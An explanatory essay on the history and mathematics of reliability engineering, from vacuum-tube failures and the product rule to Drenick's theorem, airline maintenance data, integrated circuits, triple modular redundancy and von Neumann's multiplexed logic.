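# Complexity, predictability and reliability in electronic systems and autonomous machines

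## What do reliability, predictability and uniformity mean for a machine?

Reliability engineering is the study of how often and why machines stop doing what people need them to do. Its mathematics came from nineteenth-century insurers, who had to estimate how many ships would sink and how many policyholders would die. Engineers began to speak of the reliability of machines just after the First World War, when they compared aeroplanes with one, two and four engines by counting accidents per hour of flight (Høyland and Rausand, *A brief history of reliability*, 1994).

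Reliability became a discipline of its own around 1950 because of failures in military electronics. Radios, radars and sonars then ran on vacuum tubes, glass devices that amplified and switched currents before the transistor replaced them. A destroyer carried 60 tubes in 1937 and 3,200 in 1952. Henney (1956) collected figures on how this equipment performed in *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment*, a handbook that his team wrote under a US Air Force contract. During the Second World War, up to 60 percent of the airborne equipment shipped to the Far East arrived damaged, and as much as half of the equipment and spares in storage went bad before anyone used it. Bomber crews barely got 20 hours of trouble-free operation from their electronic gear. The Navy issued a million replacement parts a year to keep 160,000 pieces of equipment running, and kept nine tubes in the supply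 line for every tube in use. In 1949, about 70 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment reportedly did not work properly.

These numbers come from several places and measure different things, and rough handling on a ship tells us little about circuits. The best are probably from the Ad Hoc Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, which the US Defense Department's research board set up in December 1950. From failure reports and records of replacement parts, the group found that radio equipment was in trouble 14 percent of the time, sonar 48 percent and radar 84 percent, and that crews replaced tubes five times as often as all other components together. That ratio seems to rest on raw totals of 180,000 tubes in 4,000 pieces of equipment and 37,000 other parts in 1,850 pieces. Crews therefore replaced 45 tubes and 20 other parts per piece of equipment in a year, which still makes the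 tube the weakest part but by a smaller margin.

### Reliability as a function of time

Carhart's *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (1952), a RAND Corporation paper, defines the reliability of a system as the probability that it will perform its required function, under operational conditions, for a specified time. Engineers still use essentially this definition. Carhart's example is a rocket motor whose thrust must stay between two limits while it burns. When many motors are measured, the reliability is the share whose thrust stays inside the limits for the whole burn. The same motor is therefore less reliable if the limits are narrower, the burn is longer or the surroundings are harsher.

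A reliability figure is close to meaningless without its conditions, as the German V-2 rocket shows. Carhart put the V-2's reliability in the German campaign against London and Antwerp at 75 to 80 percent. After the war, the Americans fired 68 V-2s at White Sands with the help of German experience and technicians, and 32 (47 percent) succeeded.

Let R(t) be the probability that a unit still works after t hours, and F(t) = 1 − R(t) the probability that it has failed by then. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, describes F(t) both as the chance that one new unit, picked at random, fails by time t and as the proportion of the whole population that fails by time t. The two are numerically equal, but switching between them causes much confusion.

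The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. For units that nobody repairs, it is the rate at which the survivors are failing at a given age. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading: it holds for this instant and may change in the next. If the rate stays at a constant value λ, then R shrinks each hour by the same fraction of what is left:

dR/dt = −λR, and since R(0) = 1, R(t) = exp(−λt).

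The mean life is then 1/λ. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the same handbook, uses λ = 0.01 failures per hour as an illustration. At that rate the mean life is 100 hours, and R(100) = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, so only about 37 percent of the units reach the mean life. Half have failed by hour 69. The mean is higher than this median because a few long-lived units pull it up.

In Henney's handbook, the engineer estimates mean life by running M units for t hours, repairing whatever breaks, counting the failures f and computing Mt/f. If 1,000 units run for 100 hours with 10 failures, the estimated mean life is 10,000 hours, which is more than a year, although the test lasted only about four days. The inference holds only if the failure rate λ is constant, which oddly implies that a unit that has worked for a thousand hours is just as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one.

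This was roughly true of tubes after their first 50 or 100 hours. They failed most often in those early hours, so manufacturers began running them in before delivery. Later failures followed the exponential curve. Maintenance crews had been replacing every tube at a fixed age, say 1,000 hours, but they learned that it was better to leave a working tube in its socket than to exchange it for an untried one. A tube that fails only because its cathode is used up does not behave this way, since it becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The exponential curve appears when failures have many unrelated causes. NIST considers it an excellent model for the long middle stretch of a product's life, between early defects and wear-out.

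In *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, Peter, Das and Pecht object that the US military's handbook of failure rates for electronic parts, like its many descendants, fits constant rates to field data without considering how the parts physically fail. When users extended its model for a 4K memory chip to a 64K chip, they got a predicted mean time between failures of 13 seconds. The criticism is a reason to check that the failure rate λ is constant before assuming it is, but not a reason to reject the reliability function R(t), which can also describe failure rates that change over time. In NIST's example of a car's fuel pump, the failure rate rises with age, and about 30 percent of the pumps fail within five years.

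### Fault, error and failure

People use "failure", "error" and "fault" interchangeably, which causes trouble, especially with computers. The usual technical meanings come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

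Suppose that one cell in a computer's memory is stuck at zero. This fault is dormant as long as the program stores only zeros there. When the program stores a one, the cell still holds zero, which is an error. If the program overwrites the cell before reading it, the error has no effect. If it reads the cell and shows a pilot the wrong altitude as a result, the system has failed. A system can therefore have many faults for years without failing, so a lack of failures does not show that it has no faults.

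It can also be hard to trace a failure to the fault that caused it. Engineers established the cause in only 6 of the 36 unsuccessful V-2 firings at White Sands. In 14 they knew what had failed but not why, and in 16 they knew only the general area. People also sometimes blame parts that are not faulty. By August 1954 Cornell University had tested some 100,000 tubes that the military had rejected, and found that about 30 percent had no defect by the military's own specifications. Some of the wartime and post-war "tube failures" must have been faults elsewhere, or no faults at all.

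The distinction between random failures and design faults is central to this subject. A random failure has a physical cause, such as a material defect or wear, and occurs in different units at different times. A design fault is a mistake in the design or the program, so every copy contains it, and it causes failure when the right conditions arise. Both hardware and software can have design faults. Avižienis and colleagues point out that microprocessor makers keep finding them throughout a chip's life and publish them in lists of "errata". Replacing a broken unit with a new one of the same design fixes a random failure but not a design fault, because the new unit contains it too.

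Even when electronics relied on tubes, physical decay explained only some failures. Bell Telephone Laboratories examined 1,763 parts other than tubes that were removed from Navy equipment between 1951 and 1953. It attributed 15 percent of the failures to unknown causes and the rest about equally to operating conditions, manufacturing defects and design deficiencies.

The formula exp(−λt) suits random failures. One can also assign a λ to a design fault, but the randomness then comes from how often the triggering conditions occur, and the figure may be worthless once the machine moves to a place where they are more common.

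### Four senses of "predictable"

Predictability is how well one can say in advance what a system will do, in a single case or on average over many. The word covers at least four different claims:

- The behaviour is fixed by rules: the same starting state and the same inputs always give the same result.
- It is computable in practice: somebody can actually work out the result beforehand, with the information and time they have.
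- It is statistically regular: single results vary, but their frequencies over many trials are stable.
- It stays within a specification: the exact result may be unknown, but it will lie inside stated limits.

Whether a machine that follows fixed rules is predictable depends on who is asking, what they know and what they want to foresee. Some gambling machines, for example, draw their symbols by a fixed arithmetical rule, so a copy with the same internal numbers would draw the same symbols. A player cannot see those numbers and so cannot compute the next draw, though a technician with access to them might. The owner does not care about the next draw but knows quite precisely what the machine will pay out over a million plays. Everyone knows that it will never pay more than the jackpot.

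A fleet of machines can be reliable, and its failures statistically regular, even though no one can predict which units will fail. If 1,000 units, each with a constant failure rate λ of 0.0001 per hour, are sent on a 100-hour job, each has a reliability of exp(−0.01), or 99 percent. If they fail independently, about 10 will fail on average, and in roughly 19 fleets out of 20 the number will be between 4 and 16. This estimate is good enough for ordering spares, but an engineer who had to name ten failing units beforehand could only choose at random, and would usually get all ten wrong.

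Another 1,000 units could have no physical defects but run a program with a counter that overflows and halts the machine after exactly 50 hours. Anyone who knows of the counter can predict every failure to the minute. The units' reliability is zero for a 100-hour job, but the counter does no harm in a 40-hour job, which is one more reason to ask what time and conditions a reliability figure assumes before accepting it.

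Users should often want a machine that stays within its specification, but the specification itself can be flawed. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is meant to do, and they note that a service can meet its written specification and still be unacceptable to users, because whoever wrote the specification left something out or misunderstood the need. People often recognise such a gap only after it has caused damage.

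### Uniformity

Uniformity is the degree to which units built to the same design behave alike. For Carhart's rocket motors, one can measure it by plotting the thrust of many motors and looking at the spread. As long as the typical motor is well inside the limits, a narrower spread means that fewer motors fall outside them, so uniformity raises reliability. Units that are nearly identical when they leave the factory may still come to behave differently because of small physical differences between them and differences in how people use them. NIST therefore distinguishes quality, the share of units that meet the specification at the start of use, from reliability, which concerns how many still meet it later.

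Uniformity also determines how much we can learn about other units by testing one. If all the units are alike, testing one is nearly the same as testing them all. The fleet with the faulty counter is perfectly uniform, so a single 50-hour test would have exposed the fault in all 1,000 machines. Without that test, uniformity makes the consequences worse, because the whole fleet stops at once. In the other fleet the failures are scattered, and 990 units keep working.

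### Complexity and autonomy

"Complex" is used loosely in this debate. It can refer to the number of parts in a system, the number of interactions among them, or the number of possible states, and these grow at very different rates. Carhart used the first two senses when he called guided missiles complex in both the number of their parts and the interactions of their functions. For the third, Avižienis and colleagues define a system's total state as its computation, communication, stored information, interconnections and physical condition.

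The destroyer of 1952 had 3,200 tubes. If any tube could affect any other, there would be about 5.1 million possible pairs. If each tube were simply on or off, there would be 2 to the power 3,200 combinations, a number with 964 digits. No real ship comes near either total, because designers keep most circuits apart and most combinations never occur. Still, the counts of parts, interactions and states differ so much that an argument about one kind of complexity may not apply to another. The number of parts matters most for random failure, because each part can break, and where all the parts must work, their reliabilities multiply. Design faults have more to do with interactions and states, because a designer can check every part and still miss a combination that fails.

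An autonomous machine selects and carries out actions without a person approving each of them. The definition is deliberately broad, covering both a thermostat and a missile of Carhart's day that carried its guidance on board and corrected its own course after launch. Autonomous machines differ in how many actions they can choose among and how much harm a wrong one can do. They need not be intelligent, and they can be predictable, as the thermostat is in all four senses.

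Autonomy changes how an error leads to failure. When a person must approve each action, a wrong internal state can produce a wrong proposal, but the person has a chance to refuse it before the machine acts. How much is lost by removing that person depends on how good they were at spotting wrong proposals, and radar and missile operators were often not very good at it. Henney's handbook quotes an account of Air Force operators in the Second World War who, under attack and with too much to do at once, forgot important calculations or got them wrong. After the war, designers set out to relieve operators of every function the equipment could perform, which added more parts that could fail.

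## Does a machine with more parts fail more often?

A rule of probability determines how much an extra part reduces a machine's reliability. Engineers call it the product rule, or Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser.

### The product rule

Take a machine with two parts that works only if both of them work. The probability that both work is the probability that the first works, multiplied by the probability that the second works given that the first does. If the fate of the first part tells us nothing about the fate of the second, the second factor is just the second part's own reliability, and R = r₁ × r₂. Each further part adds a factor, so for n parts

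R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

and if all the parts are equally reliable, R = rⁿ.

This derivation has to assume that every part is essential, which makes the machine a series system, meaning it fails as soon as any part fails. It also has to assume that the parts fail independently of each other. *Failure of Complex Equipment*, a 1953 paper in operations research, starts from the same assumptions.

Suppose a machine has 10,000 parts, each with a reliability of 0.9999. The machine's reliability is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.37, so it fails nearly two times out of three. For the machine to reach 0.99, each part needs a reliability equal to the 10,000th root of 0.99, or about 0.999999. Each part may then fail in only about one in a million jobs, instead of one in 10,000.

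| Number of parts | Each part 0.99 | Each part 0.999 | Each part 0.9999 | Each part 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

The figure 0.37 recurs in the table because R is close to exp(−nq) when each part has a small chance q of failing. Here nq is the average number of parts that fail per job, and R is about 0.37 when that average is one. These results are easy to get wrong. *Basic Concepts of Engineering Reliability* (1964), an article in the newsletter of the telephone-equipment maker Lenkurt, has a similar table that gives 0.40 for 100 parts at 0.99 and 0.19 for 200 parts, but the correct values are 0.37 and 0.13.

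The rule looks simpler in terms of failure rates. If each part has a constant failure rate λᵢ, its reliability over t hours is exp(−λᵢt), and multiplying the exponentials adds the exponents:

R(t) = exp(−Λt), where Λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ.

Doubling the number of parts of the same kind therefore doubles the failure rate. This is the mathematical basis for the claim that complex machines, meaning ones with many parts, must be unreliable.

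Historians disagree a little about when Lusser applied it to missiles. Høyland and Rausand place it in wartime Germany, where the first ten V-1 flying bombs reportedly blew up on the launching pad or fell short into the English Channel, although their builders had taken great care over the parts. They say Wernher von Braun's group was developing the V-1 and called Lusser in as a consultant. Some of this looks wrong, since von Braun's group built the V-2, and Lusser was an aircraft designer who had worked on the V-1. By the mid-1950s he was in charge of reliability at Redstone Arsenal, von Braun's development centre in Alabama. *Lusser's Law*, in The American Spectator, says he always suspected that the propulsion systems there could not be made reliable enough. The rule for multiplying independent probabilities is much older than either missile, so Lusser's contribution was to persuade missile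 engineers of its consequences for their work.

A designer can also use the rule to decide which part to improve. The gain in the machine's reliability equals the improvement in the part multiplied by the reliabilities of all the other parts, so it is largest for the least reliable part. With one part at 0.90 and nine at 0.99, the machine's reliability is 0.82. Raising the weak part by 0.01 adds 0.0091, while raising a strong one by 0.01 adds 0.0083. Designers who keep improving the weakest part will bring all the parts to about the same reliability.

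Real machines don't quite meet either assumption. Suppose that our 10,000 parts fail only when a voltage surge destroys them all, which happens on one job in 10,000. Each part still has a reliability of 0.9999, and so does the machine, because all the parts fail on the same job. The product rule underestimates the reliability of a series system when a shared cause makes its parts fail together. It also does so when some parts are not essential, such as a lamp that lights a dial. Shared causes have the opposite effect on spare copies, which are less useful if they fail together.

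In other cases the rule is too optimistic, because the product of the part reliabilities accounts only for part failures. A design fault can stop a machine even when every part is sound. The Bell Laboratories study of Navy equipment attributed more than a quarter of the failures it examined to design deficiencies.

### The tyranny of numbers

In June 1958 Jack Morton, a vice president of Bell Labs, wrote an article for the tenth anniversary of the transistor. He wrote that engineers had known for some time how, in principle, to extend people's senses and minds with digital machines. He said "the tyranny of numbers" was holding them back, because such machines needed hundreds to tens of thousands of electronic devices.

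Transistors did not remove this obstacle, because workers still had to connect them by hand. A transistor has three leads, so 10,000 transistors have 30,000 soldered joints, and one bad joint could disable a whole module of the computer. If each joint fails on one job in 100,000, the machine's reliability is only 0.74, even with perfect transistors. Faster computers needed more components, and future machines seemed likely to consist mostly of wiring. The computer designer Seymour Cray got past this limit for a time by taking great care over details, but even he could not overcome it on the CDC 8600.

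Missile and spacecraft engineers also wanted to know, before building a machine, whether it had any chance of working. *Basic Concepts of Engineering Reliability* contrasts their position with that of telephone companies, which kept equipment for twenty years or more and improved it slowly. Missiles had little precedent and changed constantly, so their designs had no time to mature through use.

In the early 1960s the US military published MIL-HDBK-217, a handbook that gave engineers a standard way to estimate reliability. In its simplest procedure, the parts-count method, the engineer multiplies the number of each type of part by a failure rate from the handbook, adjusts for part quality, and adds up the results. With made-up rates, 100 microcircuits at 0.05 failures per million hours contribute 5, and 1,000 resistors at 0.002 contribute 2. The predicted failure rate is 7 per million hours,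 or a mean time between failures of about 143,000 hours.

This is the product rule for constant failure rates, and it makes the same assumptions. Many engineers distrusted it from the start. The Lenkurt article reports that many saw statistical prediction as "an abstract numbers game", and that companies had undoubtedly wasted a lot of money on reliability programmes because they misread the data or collected them without a plan. Later critics said the handbook's predictions matched field data poorly. Peter, Das and Pecht's memory chip, with its predicted 13 seconds between failures, is an extreme example.

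The sum uses failure rates from past parts, which go out of date when manufacturers improve their processes. The rates are then all wrong in the same direction, so the errors do not partly cancel. The sum also leaves out design faults and attributes to parts some failures they did not cause, such as those that crews blamed on tubes that still worked. A parts count may still be a fair way to compare two designs that use similar parts, because the errors affect both. It is much less trustworthy as a forecast of how long one machine will run.

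The critics' objection to constant failure rates is weaker than it looks when the machine is large.

### Why large systems fail at random times

In 1960 R. F. Drenick proved that if a series system's failed parts are replaced immediately, the times between system failures approach an exponential distribution as the number of parts grows. This holds almost regardless of how the individual parts age. The system's failure rate Λ is the sum of the parts' rates, where a part's rate is now 1 divided by its mean life.

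It is easy to see roughly why. Suppose that the system has run for a long time, so that its parts have a mixture of ages, and look at it at a random moment. If Rᵢ(x) is the probability that part i lasts x hours from new, then the probability that the part now in place survives the next t hours is

1 − λᵢ × (the integral of Rᵢ(x) from 0 to t).

When t is short compared with the part's life, Rᵢ(x) stays close to 1 over the whole interval, so the integral is close to t and the part's chance of surviving is about 1 − λᵢt. This chance depends on the part's mean life but not on how the part ages. Multiplying these factors for all the parts gives approximately exp(−Λt). In a large system the next failure usually comes within such a short time, so only short t matters.

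Suppose a board has 1,000 lamps, each of which burns out exactly 1,000 hours after installation. The lifetime of a single lamp does not follow the exponential law, but if the lamps were installed at random times, the time until the next failure on the board nearly does. The probability that no lamp burns out in the next hour is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 0.3677, and the exponential law gives 0.3679. For the next three hours, the probabilities are 0.0496 and 0.0498. A technician who sees only the failures would conclude that they occur at random and could predict only their statistics. A technician with a log of installation times could also predict which lamp will fail next and the minute when it will fail.

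The theorem has several conditions:

- The parts are in series and fail independently.
- Replacement takes negligible time, and the new part is as good as the old one was when new.
- The system has run long enough to settle into a steady state. If all 1,000 lamps were new on the same day, they would all burn out together at hour 1,000.
- No single part contributes more than a negligible share of the total failure rate. Otherwise the ageing of that part shows through.
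- New parts do not fail too readily in their first moments. All the failure laws in common use satisfy this.

Collins and Huzurbazar (2014), in *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, found that Drenick's theorem had many forerunners. Telephone engineers had faced the same problem, because an exchange receives calls from thousands of subscribers, each of whom rarely makes one. Palm published a proof for that case in 1943.

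Real systems have a finite number of parts, so the study also simulated how many parts a system needs before its failure times become roughly exponential. When the parts followed one family of ageing curves, the gamma distribution, as few as 10 parts were enough. A mixture of three families needed more. In a simulation of 1,000 elements of nuclear power plant piping, each ageing by a process that is clearly not exponential, the plant's failure times again looked roughly exponential. The fit was judged by comparing curves on a plot. Because the simulations assumed the theorem's conditions, they show how quickly the limit arrives when those conditions hold, but not how often real machines meet them. Earlier work suggests that the requirements of independence and a steady state can be relaxed somewhat.

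Operators often know only how many failures occurred in how many hours. In a large system that may be enough, since the exponential law depends only on the mean. *Failure time distributions for complex equipment*, a later Los Alamos paper, concludes more generally that a system's behaviour may become simpler as it gains components.

Adding parts simplifies only the timing of the failures. It still raises Λ, so the failures come more often. A planner can predict next year's number of failures more confidently for a large machine than for a small one.

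### What airlines found

If a machine's failure rate does not depend on its age, there is little point in overhauling it at a fixed age. Airlines spent a lot of money learning this. Until the late 1950s, they removed and rebuilt each item after a set number of hours because they believed that mechanical things become less reliable with age. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), which two United Airlines employees wrote for the US Defense Department, describes how the evidence changed.

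For many types of aircraft component, United's analysts calculated the probability that an item that had reached a given age would fail in the next interval. The curves fell into six patterns. Nowlan and Heap put the last three at 89 percent combined. Maintenance engineers usually quote the breakdown of that figure shown below.

| Pattern | How the risk of failure changes with age | Share of items |
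|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then low and steady, then a sharp rise (the "bathtub curve") | 4% |
| B | Steady or slowly rising, then a sharp rise | 2% |
| C | Slowly rising, with no clear age of wear-out | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then a quick rise to a steady level | 7% |
| E | Constant at all ages | 14% |
| F | High at first, then steady or very slowly rising | 68% |

Only the items in patterns A and B, 6 percent of the total, had a distinct wear-out age. Many were simple items with one or a few ways of failing, such as tyres, brake pads and compressor blades. Complex items can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so their failures are spread over the whole life of the item. The exception is a complex item with one dominant way of failing, a case that Drenick's conditions exclude.

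Nowlan and Heap describe pattern F as "particularly applicable to electronic equipment". Electronics tend to fail either early or at a roughly constant rate, as vacuum tubes did.

The match with Drenick's theorem is good but imperfect, because the theorem gives pattern E and most items also had an early period of extra failures. One likely reason is that mechanics sometimes install a defective part or disturb something else while they work. Nowlan and Heap found that scheduled overhaul often raised the overall failure rate for this reason.

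Some complex items did age, though slowly. United's records for the Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7 jet engine gave a failure rate of 0.55 per 1,000 hours with no age limit. An overhaul at 2,000 hours would have cut this to 0.42. Over a million hours of operation, that would have prevented 136 failures but required overhauling 302 engines that had not failed, a net increase of 166 engines in the shop. The overhaul was therefore worthwhile only if it cost less than about 45 percent as much as a repair, or if failures in service were expensive for other reasons. Airlines soon scheduled far fewer overhauls. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 scheduled them for 339 items, and the programme for the later DC-10 for only seven.

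The percentages are shares of item types at one airline, so they do not measure what share of failures follows each pattern. According to ReliaMag's *The Six Failure Patterns*, NASA dates the data to 1968, and aircraft have changed since. The rarity of the bathtub curve seems to hold up better than the exact numbers. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reports that 3 to 4 percent of items followed the curve in studies by United, Broberg (1973) and the US Navy (1982).

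Nowlan and Heap also believed that failures are "inevitable in any complex equipment". A light aircraft of the 1930s had one piston engine, fixed landing gear and no wing flaps. A modern airliner has several jet engines, retractable gear, de-icing, cabin pressure control and elaborate electronics. They wrote that some individual items had become more reliable, but the number of items had multiplied vastly. Designers of simple equipment could also make parts heavier and bulkier than necessary, while designers of high-performance aircraft had to trade durability for lightness.

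Much of this argument is about what customers will pay for. It assumes that the quality of parts improves more slowly than their number grows. That was a fair description of aircraft, but in electronics quality improved faster than the number of parts grew.

### Minuteman and the integrated circuit

The Minuteman was a US Air Force nuclear missile kept in underground silos from 1962. Its guidance system ran continuously so that the missile could be launched at short notice. If such a system had 10,000 essential parts and the Air Force accepted one failure a year, each part could fail only about once in 88 million hours. A planner who assumed that parts would stay as unreliable as they were in the 1950s would have judged the missile impractical.

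The Air Force instead paid for electronic components made under much stricter control, with processes that the makers kept improving as they learned why parts failed. The components were good enough that "Minuteman reliability" remained a standard description for high-quality parts well into the 1970s, and the Air Force based its requirements for satellite parts on the same processes.

The quality of these parts depended on continued effort. In the 1990s the US government dropped some of the military standards for them. When important satellites began to fail in the early 2000s, reviews of the failures pointed to that decision, although cost pressure and the military's shrinking share of the chip market also contributed.

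The integrated circuit went much further. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments tried to get around the tyranny of numbers by building all the components of a module in a single slab of material, and Robert Noyce's silicon version made the idea practical. The Air Force and NASA were among the main early buyers, and the Minuteman II used integrated circuits in large numbers.

The number of transistors on a chip then rose about 35 million-fold, from 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, to 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, an AI processor announced in 2022. Suppose, for illustration, that the 4004 failed once in a million hours. If transistors had stayed equally reliable and the product rule applied to them one by one, an H100 would fail about every 100 seconds, but chips like it run for months or years.

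Several things explain the difference, and each of them breaks a step in the naive calculation.

Putting the transistors on one chip removed most of the joints. Building the 4004 from separate transistors would have required 6,900 connections to their leads. The chip has 16 pins, and the factory lays down the rest of the wiring as metal on the silicon in the same process that makes the transistors. The number of parts that a person had to handle and solder, which was Morton's complaint, fell even as the number of transistors rose.

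Factories also test chips before sale and discard the defective ones, which removes chips that might have failed in service. Early production lines rejected around 90 percent of their output, which was tolerable because a finished chip was cheap compared with a hand-wired module. A hand-wired computer with one bad joint was too expensive to discard, so someone had to find the joint.

The transistors on a chip are not independent either, because the factory makes them together, in the same steps, on the same piece of silicon. A speck of dust or a badly controlled step can ruin many at once, so the part that can fail is in effect closer to a patch of silicon than to a single transistor. The number of such defects depends more on the area of the chip and the number of manufacturing steps than on the number of transistors, and manufacturers fitted more transistors into the same area as they shrank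 them.

Finally, manufacturers knew the product rule and worked to counter it. A chip with a thousand times as many transistors would be unsaleable if each were as likely to fail as before, so they had to make each new generation of transistors more reliable than the last. Designers also added spare memory rows and error-correcting codes, so the rule's assumption that every part is essential no longer held.

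The failure rate of a single transistor means little at this scale. If an H100 also failed once in a million hours, dividing that rate among its transistors would give each a mean life of about nine trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe. No transistor lasts that long, because the material wears out. The division is valid arithmetic, but nobody could measure such a low rate on one transistor and then multiply to get the chip's rate.

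The product rule is correct, but the number of parts is a poor guide to reliability unless one also knows how the quality of each part changed. The early arguments were based on the formula Λ = nλ, with λ fixed and n growing. Chip makers reduced λ about as fast as they raised n, largely because they had to.

That works only within the chip. A computer with 10,000 chips is a series system again if the job needs every chip. If each chip fails once in a million hours, the first failure comes after 100 hours on average. With 100,000 chips, it comes after 10. To run for longer, the computer has to keep working after it loses a chip.

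## Can copies and voting make a machine more reliable than its parts?

A machine can survive the loss of a part if it has a spare, but something has to detect the loss and switch to the spare. Detecting the loss is easy when the part goes dead, but a faulty computer may keep producing answers that look normal and are wrong. If two copies disagree, the machine can tell that something is wrong, but not which copy is at fault. With three copies, it can use whatever answer at least two of them give. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy.

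### Three copies and a voter

Suppose that each copy works for the whole job with probability r, independently of the others. All three work with probability r³. Exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r), because any one of the three can be the one that fails. The probability that a majority works is the sum:

R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

When r is 0.9, R is 0.972, so the chance of failure drops from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. When r is 0.99, it drops from 1 percent to 0.03 percent. But when r is 0.4, R is only 0.352. The break-even point is r = 0.5, because voting among three copies makes the more likely outcome even more likely, including when that outcome is failure.

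If nobody repairs them, all copies reach that condition eventually. With a constant failure rate λ, r is exp(−λt), which falls below one half after 0.69/λ hours. For copies with a mean life of 1,000 hours, the reliabilities are:

| Length of job | One copy | Three copies with a perfect voter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.905 | 0.975 |
| 500 hours | 0.607 | 0.657 |
| 693 hours | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.368 | 0.306 |
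| 2,000 hours | 0.135 | 0.050 |

The trio also has a shorter mean life than a single copy. While all three copies run, failures occur at a rate of 3λ, so the first comes after 1/(3λ) hours on average. The two remaining copies must then both work, and one of them fails after another 1/(2λ) hours on average. The total is 5/(6λ), or 833 hours in the example. The machine has then lost its majority, although one copy still works and has an average of 1,000 hours left.

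One remedy is to shut down a good copy together with the first bad one and run on the last copy alone, which raises the mean life to 4/3 of a single copy's. Repair helps far more, raising the trio's mean life from 833 hours to about 17,500 if technicians replace each failed copy within ten hours on average. Because voting keeps the machine's output correct after a copy fails, the voter has to report every disagreement so that technicians know to make the repair.

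The voter can fail too. By the product rule, a voter with reliability v changes the formula to R = v(3r² − 2r³). If each copy has reliability 0.9, the machine reaches 0.962 with a voter at 0.99 but only 0.875 with a voter at 0.9, which is worse than a single copy. If the voter's reliability is below 8/9, the machine is less reliable than a single copy, however reliable the copies are. This is usually not a serious problem, because comparing three answers takes much less circuitry than computing them.

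Voting more often also helps. Suppose that a computer with a reliability of 0.9 consists of seven equal modules, each with a reliability of 0.985. Triplicating each module and voting after each one gives a failure chance of about 0.5 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for a single vote at the end. Voting after every module lets the machine survive failures in different modules of different copies, such as the second module of one copy and the fifth of another, which would together ruin the result if there were only a final vote. IBM used this design, with seven triplicated modules, in the computer that steered the Saturn V moon rocket. Designers can also triplicate the voters between modules, so that a bad voter does no more harm than a bad copy, but the last vote has no backup.

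### When every part is noisy

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked whether one could build a reliable computer if every component, including the voters, were unreliable. The work began as lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and was published in 1956. He modelled a computer as a network of simple switches, or "organs", which could stand for vacuum tubes or nerve cells. Each time an organ acts, it independently gives the wrong output with probability ε. Unlike a failed copy, which stays failed, an organ that errs once may well be right the next time.

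Small errors build up quickly in such a network. A memory can hold one bit by feeding its output back to its input in every cycle. After s cycles, the probability that the bit is still correct is 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)^s/2. If ε is 0.005, this is 68 percent after 100 cycles and 50.3 percent after 500, barely better than a coin toss.

A majority organ, which takes three inputs and outputs the value that most of them have, can counteract this. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently, the output is wrong with probability

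η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The last bracket is the triple-redundancy formula applied to errors. If each voting organ errs 1 percent of the time (ε = 0.01), an input error rate of 10 percent falls to 3.7 percent after one vote, 1.4 percent after two and 1.06 percent after three, and settles at about 1.03 percent. It can't fall below 1 percent because the last organ to act errs that often. With ε = 0.2, an input error rate of 10 percent rises to 22 percent after one vote and 27 percent after two, and approaches 50 percent.

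A majority vote of three can improve reliability only if the voting organ's own error probability, ε, is less than 1/6. When the inputs are only slightly better than chance, taking the majority multiplies their advantage by 1.5, while the organ's noise multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is more than 1, which requires ε to be less than 1/6.

A computer also needs organs that combine different signals, and an error in any one signal can spoil their output. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing steps with votes, and his proof required an error rate ε below 0.0073, or about one error in 137 operations. The resulting machines were impractically large. The construction roughly triples the number of organs for every step in the longest chain of operations, so a calculation 160 steps deep needs about 2 × 10^76 organs. He remarked that this was somewhat more than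 the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles of lines

His better method, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same message. The message is "yes" if at least 93 percent of the wires are on and "no" if at most 7 percent are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. The method also replaces each organ with N organs that work in parallel on the separate wires.

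Each operation may roughly double the share of wrong wires in a bundle. A second set of organs, called the restoring organ, then pushes the bundle back towards all-on or all-off by splitting the wires and recombining them in a scrambled order. The scrambling is essential because wires with a common history may carry the same error when the restoring organ compares them.

This method also avoids the limit set by the last organ, because von Neumann in effect redefined the output as a whole bundle, which no single organ decides. Lighting a single lamp, however, still requires something reliable to read the bundle.

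The method works if ε is below about 0.0107. He calculated the chance of a malfunction in a single multiplexed operation for ε = 0.005:

| Wires in a bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.027 |
| 5,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The editor of a 2010 edition recalculated the table and got values up to about five times higher for the largest bundles, but this hardly changes the number of wires needed.

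For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, von Neumann asked for an average of eight hours between errors. That means one error per 1.4 × 10¹³ operations on average, which requires bundles of about 14,000 wires. The method also needs three organs per wire, so the computer would need about 105 million tubes. He called this impractical for the technology of his time. However, he assumed an extremely pessimistic error rate, at which the same computer without protection would make 2.5 million errors a second.

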